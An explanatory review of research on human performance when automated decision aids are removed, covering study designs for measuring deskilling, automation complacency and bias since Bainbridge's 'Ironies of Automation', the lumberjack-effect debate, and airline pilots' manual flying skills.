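# What happens to human judgement when automated advice is withdrawn

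## What withdrawal can reveal and how it is measured

A *decision aid* is any automated system that gives a person a warning, prediction, recommendation or answer, from an alarm to a chatbot. While the aid works, the person and the machine produce the result together, so an observer cannot easily tell how much of it the person could have managed alone. *Withdrawal* is the loss of access to an aid the person has been using, whether through failure, an outage, a ban or deliberate removal. It reveals the person's *unassisted performance*, which is how well they do the task with no decision aid present.

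In May 2024 a ransomware attack on Ascension, an American health system with 140 hospitals, locked staff out of patient records, some phones and the software for ordering tests and drugs. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse in Wichita, Kansas, could not scan a drug as she normally would, and by her own account nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong one before she noticed. KFF Health News, which reported her story in *Experts*, could not check clinicians' accounts against patient records. Watson had used paper charts for about half her career, but the hospital had since dropped the routines that carried paper orders promptly to other departments.

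Her near miss has several possible causes. The scan was a safety check, and it was missing. She may also have come to rely on the scanner to catch mistakes, or have been out of practice at catching them herself. Her account doesn't show which of these contributed, and most reports of withdrawal leave the same uncertainty.

### Five reasons performance can fall

The simplest reason judgement can worsen when an aid is withdrawn is that the aid's information is gone. A nurse without a scanner has less information, however skilled she is. This loss appears at once and ends when the aid comes back, and it leaves her judgement no worse than that of a colleague who never had one.

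Attention may also have lapsed. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. *Automation bias* means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Both begin while the aid is still in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its organisers had deliberately included many errors in the test set, but the readers are unlikely to have lost their skill between sessions. Someone who has come to rely on prompts may keep waiting for them after the aid is withdrawn.

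*Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Missed learning* is the failure to acquire a skill because the aid did the work that would have taught it. *Deskilling* covers both when technology is the cause, without distinguishing them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports on accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks when they lost an automated system after more than a decade, which is a case of skill decay. The same article includes a case of missed learning, in which software engineers scored 50% on a quiz about a coding task they had just done with AI help, against 67% for engineers who had worked without it.

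Finally, people may be as able as before but try less hard. *Persistence* is the willingness to keep working on a hard problem instead of skipping it. It plausibly depends on *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do a task by their own effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with a chatbot available, removed the chatbot without warning and counted how often they pressed a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability. But skips may also reflect ability, since someone who never learned the method has more reason to skip.

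The distinctions have practical weight. A hospital can print a backup drug list overnight, but it cannot restore a decayed skill overnight.

### A worked example

Suppose two comparable groups of people judge whether news claims are true, at first unaided. One group then practises with a decision aid, while the other, a *never-assisted control group*, practises on the same claims without it. At the end, both groups work unaided. These invented figures show the share of correct answers.

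| Group | Before | During practice | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 70% | 82% | 68% |
| Never-assisted | 70% | 72% | 74% |

The aided group drops 14 points when the aid goes. Most of that is lost help: 12 of the 14 points only return the group to its starting level of 70%. The other 2 points lie below that level and suggest decay. Meanwhile the controls improved by 4 points through practice alone, an improvement the aided group missed. The final gap between the groups is therefore

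74 − 68 = (70 − 68) + (74 − 70) = 2 points of decay + 4 points of missed learning.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against reading the drop in performance when an aid is withdrawn as lost skill. Trattner calls the difference between performance with and without the aid at a given moment "tool-removal cost". It measures what the aid contributes now, so a better aid would make the drop larger without changing anybody's skill. Trattner separately estimates the effect of past use by comparing later unaided performance after different kinds of practice.

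The split into 2 and 4 rests on several assumptions, and the least secure is that the questions are equally hard in every phase. If the last set were 3 points harder, the aided group would really have gained 1 point and the controls 7. The apparent decay would disappear, but the gap between the groups would still be 6 points because both answered the same questions, which makes the gap a more reliable measure than the split.

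With 200 people per group answering ten questions in each phase, and every answer treated as independent, the margin of error on either difference is about 3 points, so the 2-point fall could be due to chance but the 6-point gap is unlikely to be. The figures are also net, so the aided group may have learned some things and forgotten others. The labels "decay" and "missed learning" hold only if both groups were equally attentive and tried equally hard at the end. Surprise or fatigue may also affect a test straight after removal, so Trattner recommends a further test after a delay, for example of 7 to 14 days.

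The groups must also stay comparable. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 controls, so the remaining controls were probably the stronger ones. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and exclusions were nearly equal. The final gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, though other details had also changed.

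The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Trattner imagines one group that scores 70% after practising with AI, a second that scores 70% after practising without it, and a third that scores 60% with no extra practice. The AI group's gain is 10 points compared with the third group and zero compared with the second.

### What each study design can show

The before-and-after design is the easiest to run. It compares unaided work from before an aid arrived with unaided work once people have grown used to it, and researchers can use it with real professionals and existing records. Budzyń and colleagues did so for colonoscopy in four Polish centres, where unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of procedures. As Sánchez points out, a trend over time, a different mix of patients or the season could also explain the fall. In the worked example, researchers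 using this design would have only the 70 and the 68, without the second row. They could suspect decay, but they could not detect missed learning, because a doctor who would have improved without the aid, but did not, shows no change.

In a fixed sequence with removal, everyone works with the aid and then without it. This design captures the moment of withdrawal, but fatigue and practice also build up over the sequence, so their effects are hard to separate from those of withdrawal. Adding a randomly chosen group that never has the aid largely solves this problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Every group improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people without AI, by 1.66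 where hints were expensive and by 1.32 where they were cheap. Only the comparison with the no-AI group suggests that people with cheap hints missed some learning. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between those two groups was significant only in a one-sided test at the lenient 10% level.

Even with a control group, when help always comes first and is then removed, the effect of no longer having help is confounded with the disruption of losing it. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this in their second experiment by giving the controls a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same point as the chatbot.

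Randomised removal goes further. Researchers decide by lot who loses the aid and when, so that some people keep it while others lose it on the same day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. Their measure of deskilling, the "skilling effect", is

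skilling effect at time *t* = average result of people aided until *t* but not at *t* − average result of people never aided.

In the worked example, the difference is 68 − 74 = −6. To distinguish decay from missed learning, researchers also need the starting level. The same trial also helps isolate changes in how people use the aid. If newcomers to the aid scored 85% and long-time users scored 82% on the same day, the 3-point gap would suggest that long use had made people either too trusting of the advice or too ready to ignore it.

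This design needs many participants, because a trial over ten periods has 20 different schedules and each needs people. Many trials instead randomise assistance case by case, so the "unaided" decisions come from people who may have used the aid on the previous case, and the trial has no participants who never receive assistance. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They regard how to measure deskilling rigorously as an open question.

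A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that removes the aid, such as a ban, an outage or the Ascension attack. It lets researchers observe people doing real work with real stakes, and its timing usually has nothing to do with those people's skills. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages of a single service are common, but users can then switch to a rival, which makes it harder to compare work with and without the aid. The main weakness of natural experiments is that other things often fail at the same time. Ascension's staff lost phones and laboratory results along with their scanners, so even perfect records of their errors would not isolate the effect of any one aid. Researchers must also find a comparison group after the fact, and people who never used the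 aid may differ from those who did in many other ways.

### Measuring anxiety about deciding alone

*Decision anxiety* is worry, hesitation or avoidance when a person must decide without the usual aid. For example, a nurse may give the right drug but be frightened throughout. There is no accepted measure of decision anxiety.

Of the available measures, questionnaires have the wording that comes closest to describing withdrawal. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of AI Dependence on Work Engagement*, a one-year study, includes the item "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. *Perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency* uses a scale with a section on "withdrawal reactions" such as frustration and irritability. But such items are usually combined with others into a broader score. The nine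 items in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* cover stress when working without AI, low confidence without its confirmation, and using it more than intended, so a student could score fairly high without feeling any anxiety.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found no common framework. Researchers had borrowed scales from work on social media, computers and, in one case, fast food. Another review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, lists at least seven instruments for chatbots alone, each with few supporting studies. Several are statistically reliable. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports values between 0.87 and 0.92 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related items. But consistent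 answers don't establish what the items measure, and that review finds that the scales cover overlapping but different things. Judging by the sample items in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, the similarly named AI Anxiety Scale is no substitute, because it concerns fear of AI itself, such as the fear that it will take someone's job.

Researchers can also ask participants how confident they are in each decision. Trattner recommends asking for the probability that the chosen answer is correct and scoring it by the squared error, where lower is better. Being 90% confident scores 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. Confidence can fall without indicating a problem. If the aided group in the example became 68% confident after the advice was removed, its confidence would match its accuracy.

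Decision time can show hesitation that accuracy does not. In the last phase of the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who had previously been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI. The extra 20 seconds could reflect worry, weaker skill or greater care.

Skipped tasks are just as ambiguous. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to decline to answer, even when the advice was wrong. People may therefore skip more tasks after withdrawal partly because they return to their ordinary caution. To attribute the increase to anxiety, researchers would have to ask people how they feel at the moment the advice is withdrawn, and ask the same questions of people who never had advice, since they also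 worry about hard decisions.

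## Complacency and failed takeovers among system operators since 1983

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how people who run complex systems, such as process plant operators, pilots and air traffic controllers, respond when automation fails. As computers took over more of the control, these people spent more time watching, but their employers still relied on them to step in when a computer failed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why this expectation was often unrealistic.

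### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks nobody knows how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also monitor the automation and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skill at the controls. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has long only watched may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because a strange value could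 come from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

To find a fault, operators need to know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argues that people build this knowledge by acting on the plant and seeing the result, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would have no chance to learn those skills. The older operators' own skills could also fade without practice.

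Even a fully practised operator would lack an up-to-date picture of the plant when taking over. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a computer immediately has no time for this and has to make decisions with very little information.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is harder still when a computer makes decisions faster, and from more information, than a person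 could. The operator cannot check each step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the human judgement that the designer thought inadequate for the job.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

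Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She points out that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that assurance, the job combines boredom with heavy responsibility. She also cites a preliminary study in which operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easier to control, whether by hand or through good automation. The study was correlational and concerned the job as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about decision anxiety during a takeover.

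Most of this is reasoning from earlier research, and some of the experiments that Bainbridge cites complicate it. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft reported more planning when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. They reported less planning when the difficulty came from outside conditions and the autopilot was handling it.

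Her argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because the less often automation fails, the less practice its operators get. Airlines later faced this problem in pilots' manual flying.

### Missed failures in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people notice failures in automation they have grown used to. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

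The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine alternated. Parasuraman and colleagues describe this as the first empirical evidence that automation complacency harms performance.

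Alternating reliability presumably gave people a reason to keep checking. Checking less may be sensible when automation is dependable and other work is pressing, but one of the routines in the constant condition was consistently poor.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They evidently could spot failures, and lost the habit of looking only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. Skill decay is therefore unlikely to explain the failures they missed, especially since the experiment was short. The result also suggests that employers create the conditions for complacency when they automate one task and fill the freed time with others. It is less pessimistic than Bainbridge's account of vigilance, although the 30-minute sessions barely reached the limit she gave.

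The automation stayed on throughout, so the experiment concerns what people do before they notice a failure and know they need to take over.

### Deciding alone after an adviser fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the decisions people make after they notice that automation has failed. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. The researchers varied how much control participants kept while the program worked. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide without it.

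Slow decisions after the failure were associated with low *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening and anticipating what will happen next. People stayed more aware and were better able to resume manual work under partial automation, in which they still took part in the decision, than under full automation.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only approves a route may not consider the alternatives, as they would have to if they worked it out themselves. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) connects this to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember better what they have produced themselves. But the link between awareness and speed was a correlation, so low awareness may not have caused the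 delay.

The participants could still navigate, and the facts they needed may have been in front of them, but they had not been thinking about them. This kind of loss therefore does not fit neatly under either decay or missing information. Unlike a decayed skill, awareness can return within minutes, if the person has that long.

To measure situation awareness, researchers often freeze a simulation at random moments and ask participants about its current state. Kaber and Endsley did this in an experiment with ten levels of automation. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. Each level divided four parts of the work differently between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to the student three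 times, for one minute each, at unpredictable moments.

While the automation worked, students completed the most tasks when the computer only helped them carry out their own choices. They completed fewer when it also helped generate strategies, perhaps because considering its suggestions added to their workload.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Researchers had usually treated automation as a choice between assigning a task to the person or to the machine.

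### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named two forms of automation bias: *errors of omission*, in which people miss a problem that the automation did not flag, and *errors of commission*, in which they follow its wrong advice. Yet organisations introduced the technology explicitly to reduce human error, according to *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids.

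The 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit illustrates omission. The crew tried to take off without correctly setting the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning system should have alerted them, but it did not work, and they had not checked the settings themselves. All but one of the people on board died. Kaber and Endsley attribute the accident to the crew's reliance on the warning. A single accident cannot prove that, since crews also forgot checks before such warnings existed.

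The case shows how withdrawal can go unnoticed. An alarm is silent both when it has failed and when it has found nothing wrong, so people can lose this kind of aid without realising it. Users of a chatbot, by contrast, know at once when it goes down.

Wickens describes an experiment on commission, in which participants steered a simulated NASA robotic arm past hazards to a target. They used one of three arrangements:

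- They steered by hand, using coordinates for the route.
- They steered by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path.
- An autopilot followed the orange line while they supervised.

After several hours of practice with faultless automation, participants completed six more runs without a failure. On the seventh run, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was near a hazard also failed. People who steered by hand also received wrong coordinates, which made the comparison fairer.

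On the normal runs, performance improved with each step up in automation. On the seventh run, the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone most often when people were supervising the autopilot. The orange line alone had improved performance on the normal runs and reduced it very little on the seventh. Wickens attributes much of the autopilot group's difficulty to their failure to monitor the process, because people look less at a process when automation is handling it.

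Once automated advice is withdrawn, people should stop making errors of commission, including those seen in more recent tests with misleading AI, because they have no advice left to follow. They may still make errors of omission if they keep waiting for a prompt.

### Degree of automation and the cost of failure

The robotic arm experiment compared different *degrees of automation*. The degree depends on which stage of the work the machine supports and how much it does at that stage. Wickens gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. It could show all nearby aircraft, or do more at the same stage by showing only the most dangerous one. At a later stage, it could suggest "climb or turn left". At the highest degree, it would order a climb or carry it out.

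An aid counts as more automated if it works at a later stage or does more within a stage. Researchers therefore cannot say which of two aids has the higher degree of automation when one does more at an early stage and the other does more at a late stage.

Wickens expects more automation to help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. He calls this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how members of their group tested the idea in 2014. Their meta-analysis statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

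Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by result, counting results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. When there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

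Suppose people return to manual work after using systems A, B and C, listed from least to most automated. If they do worse after B than after A, and worse still after C, performance falls as automation rises in all three pairs, so tau is −1. It would be −1 whether performance fell by 2% or by 50%, provided the differences were significant. Tau measures how consistently the results follow the degree of automation, but does not measure the size of the harm.

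The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation fairly consistently improved routine work. Participants also tended to report a lower workload, though that trend was weak and two experiments found a strong opposite trend. After an automation breakdown, people who had used more automation tended to do worse when they resumed the task by hand. Five of the nine experiments that measured this found a decline, and three found no relation.

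Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment was among the exceptions. Its tau for return to manual work was 0.03, and situation awareness rose with automation (tau = 0.60). Wickens calls the overall loss of awareness weak and notes that the correlation does not show that this loss caused the poor takeovers.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids for choosing an action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for return to manual work. The researchers concluded that people cope better with a failure if they have kept some part in choosing what to do. That fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it is weak support for a design rule, because the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments. The others did not measure a return to manual work.

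Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand, so they had little long-established skill to lose. The results therefore concern attention and awareness over a few hours and do not test Bainbridge's prediction that skills decay over years. None of the experiments included training with deliberate automation failures, which other research had found to affect how people use automation.

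### The dispute over real control rooms

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex workplaces. They report that levels-of-automation models rarely predicted how operators performed in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control. They accept that the models' predictions may be useful for simple work.

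Their first objection is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with automation in the experiment with airline pilots, worsened in the one with military personnel and showed no relation to automation in the other two. Of the four, only the experiment with working air traffic controllers measured performance after a return to manual work, and it found no relation to the degree of automation. That is too little evidence to establish or rule out the lumberjack effect among professionals.

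Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "degree of automation" describes real systems. They cite a US aviation report on several airlines that gave their pilots a fixed scale of automation levels and later abandoned it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These are good reasons not to build a cockpit policy around the levels, but they have less bearing on whether people struggle when a particular aid fails.

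In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Crews worked through procedures on a computerised system, either manually or at one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen their handling of a fault, and it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

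In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues agreed that research with real operators was scarce but denied that this experiment had tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. This objection is the most important one for the question of withdrawal, because no crew in the experiment lost its aid.

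They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment, with eight crews in each condition, may also have been too small to detect a difference in how well the crews handled the fault.

The lumberjack effect is a claim about both routine work and failures. Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the 2019 paper that it included no measure of routine performance. But in their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed a then-unpublished result from this research under routine performance. If that result came from routine work, it could not count against a prediction about failures.

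The operators' ratings of problems associated with being "out of the loop" worsened reliably as automation increased, but their performance did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore gave the ratings little weight, while Wickens and colleagues considered them the data most relevant to the question. Operators may sense a weakness that a short test does not expose, but they may also be repeating a common belief about automation. Wickens and colleagues regard the effect in real workplaces as unresolved.

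In research that Wickens presented in 2021, 48 participants with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It gave faultless advice over several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another one. Despite their experience, participants were much less successful at keeping aircraft apart on this first failure. The drop was much smaller among the half who had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, which let them see the new conflict for themselves. The experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it cannot show whether more automation makes the drop in performance larger.

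## Pilots' skills after years of automated flight

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand, pass tests of that skill, and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. Their unassisted performance therefore tests Bainbridge's prediction about skill decay better than the performance of students who have only just learned a task.

### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and later took a test. They expressed the loss as

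d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of scores.

A d of −1 means the average person has dropped to a level that only about 16% of people were below when training ended. The main analysis used 178 of the results.

| Time without practice | Results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
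| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Losses tended to be larger after longer gaps, but they did not grow steadily. People appear to have lost more after two weeks than after two months, probably because researchers used different tasks for different gaps. For gaps of more than a year, the loss is given as 1.4 in the abstract but 1.27 in the table, based on only three results. Half the results concern gaps of a week or less, and nearly nine in ten come from laboratories.

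Later analyses found smaller losses over short gaps. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, considered only skills with a physical component and left out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. In studies from before 1999, the period that Arthur and colleagues covered, the average loss of accuracy within a week was only 0.13. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on 457 reports and found that accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers only research relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between loss and time. These averages show that people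 lose skills they don't use, but not how quickly they lose them in a particular job.

Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss for cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions (1.15), than for physical tasks, which depend on strength or coordination (0.75). Some psychologists had expected the opposite, because people can rehearse a cognitive task in their heads. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies with such rehearsal, so their results describe people who had stopped practising even mentally. A pilot who keeps working out where the aircraft should be while the computer navigates is still rehearsing, and might lose much less.

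Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same contrast in an older experiment, in which they trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had retained their control of the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Unlike these trainees, airline pilots fly every month and can sometimes switch the automation off.

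### Hand-flying and recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. On average they had flown about 5,900 hours commercially, 3,600 of them in highly automated aircraft, and all had just passed a routine licence check. They then followed radio beams towards a runway through cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down. They had no autopilot, automatic throttle or *flight director*, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make. The runway was still hidden at the height where they needed to see it, so they had to climb away.

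Examiners rated the handling of 78% of the pilots as desirable and that of the other 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed. The number of manual approaches ranged from none to ten, and its correlation with variation in airspeed was −0.44 after adjustment for total hours. Pilots with long experience of older, less automated aircraft made smoother control movements but did not fly more accurately.

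Ebbatson tested whether recent hand-flying correlated with more than 70 measures of pilots' skill, so chance alone would make about four of the correlations significant. Twelve were significant, and all of them favoured pilots with more recent practice. A harder problem is that pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand. If better pilots choose to do so more often, some of the correlation comes from skill leading to practice.

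In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) reduced this problem by comparing short-haul and long-haul pilots, since a pilot's routes largely determine how many landings they make. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots two to four. An airline picked the 126 participants at random, which matters because pilots who doubt their skills may not volunteer. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet.

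Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The long-haul captains averaged nearly 15,000 hours, more than four times as many as the short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for their lack of recent landings.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested the two most contrasting groups at the end of a simulated night flight. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits that apply in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large.

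The captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers and flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times heavier than the first officers' A320. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, but *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) still treats aircraft type as a possible confounding factor. The captains' latest simulator training had concentrated on executive decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

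Haslbeck and Hörmann's experiment supports the conclusion that infrequent practice reduces pilots' accuracy. It cannot isolate the effect of flight deck automation, which they blame in their subtitle, because both fleets were highly automated. The long-haul pilots landed less often because their flights were longer, and they would have done so even without an autopilot.

In a 1995 simulator experiment by Veillette, pilots used to automated aircraft deviated further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones. In *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006), an instructor rated 110 experienced pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Those more inclined to use automated modes flew less well by hand and scanned their instruments less effectively. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to their aircraft or habits, so the groups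 may have differed from the start.

Pilots do not always judge their own decline accurately. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. But in a 2008 study by Gillen, pilots rated their skills more highly than their simulator performance justified, and they flew below the standard for certification.

### Keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults

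Besides controlling the aircraft, pilots flying without automation must know where they are, plan the next step and recognise when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested these abilities separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours spent about five hours in the experiment, flying to an airport that was new to most of them. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

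The pilots' basic control held up fairly well. During the arrival, without autopilot or flight director, they went off course on 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With full automation, the figures were 0 and 1. The differences were not significant, though a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

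Casner and colleagues' result is compatible with the losses that Haslbeck and Hörmann found by measuring every deviation from the ideal path. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a speed more than 10 knots off. A pilot can become less precise for years before making errors that large.

In another test, the pilots navigated by radio beacons and paper charts, without the *flight management computer*, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns crews of them.

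| Task without the usual aid | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Reach a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
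| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could tune the radio and reach the beacon, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Four pilots read out a lower altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the navigation without any of these errors.

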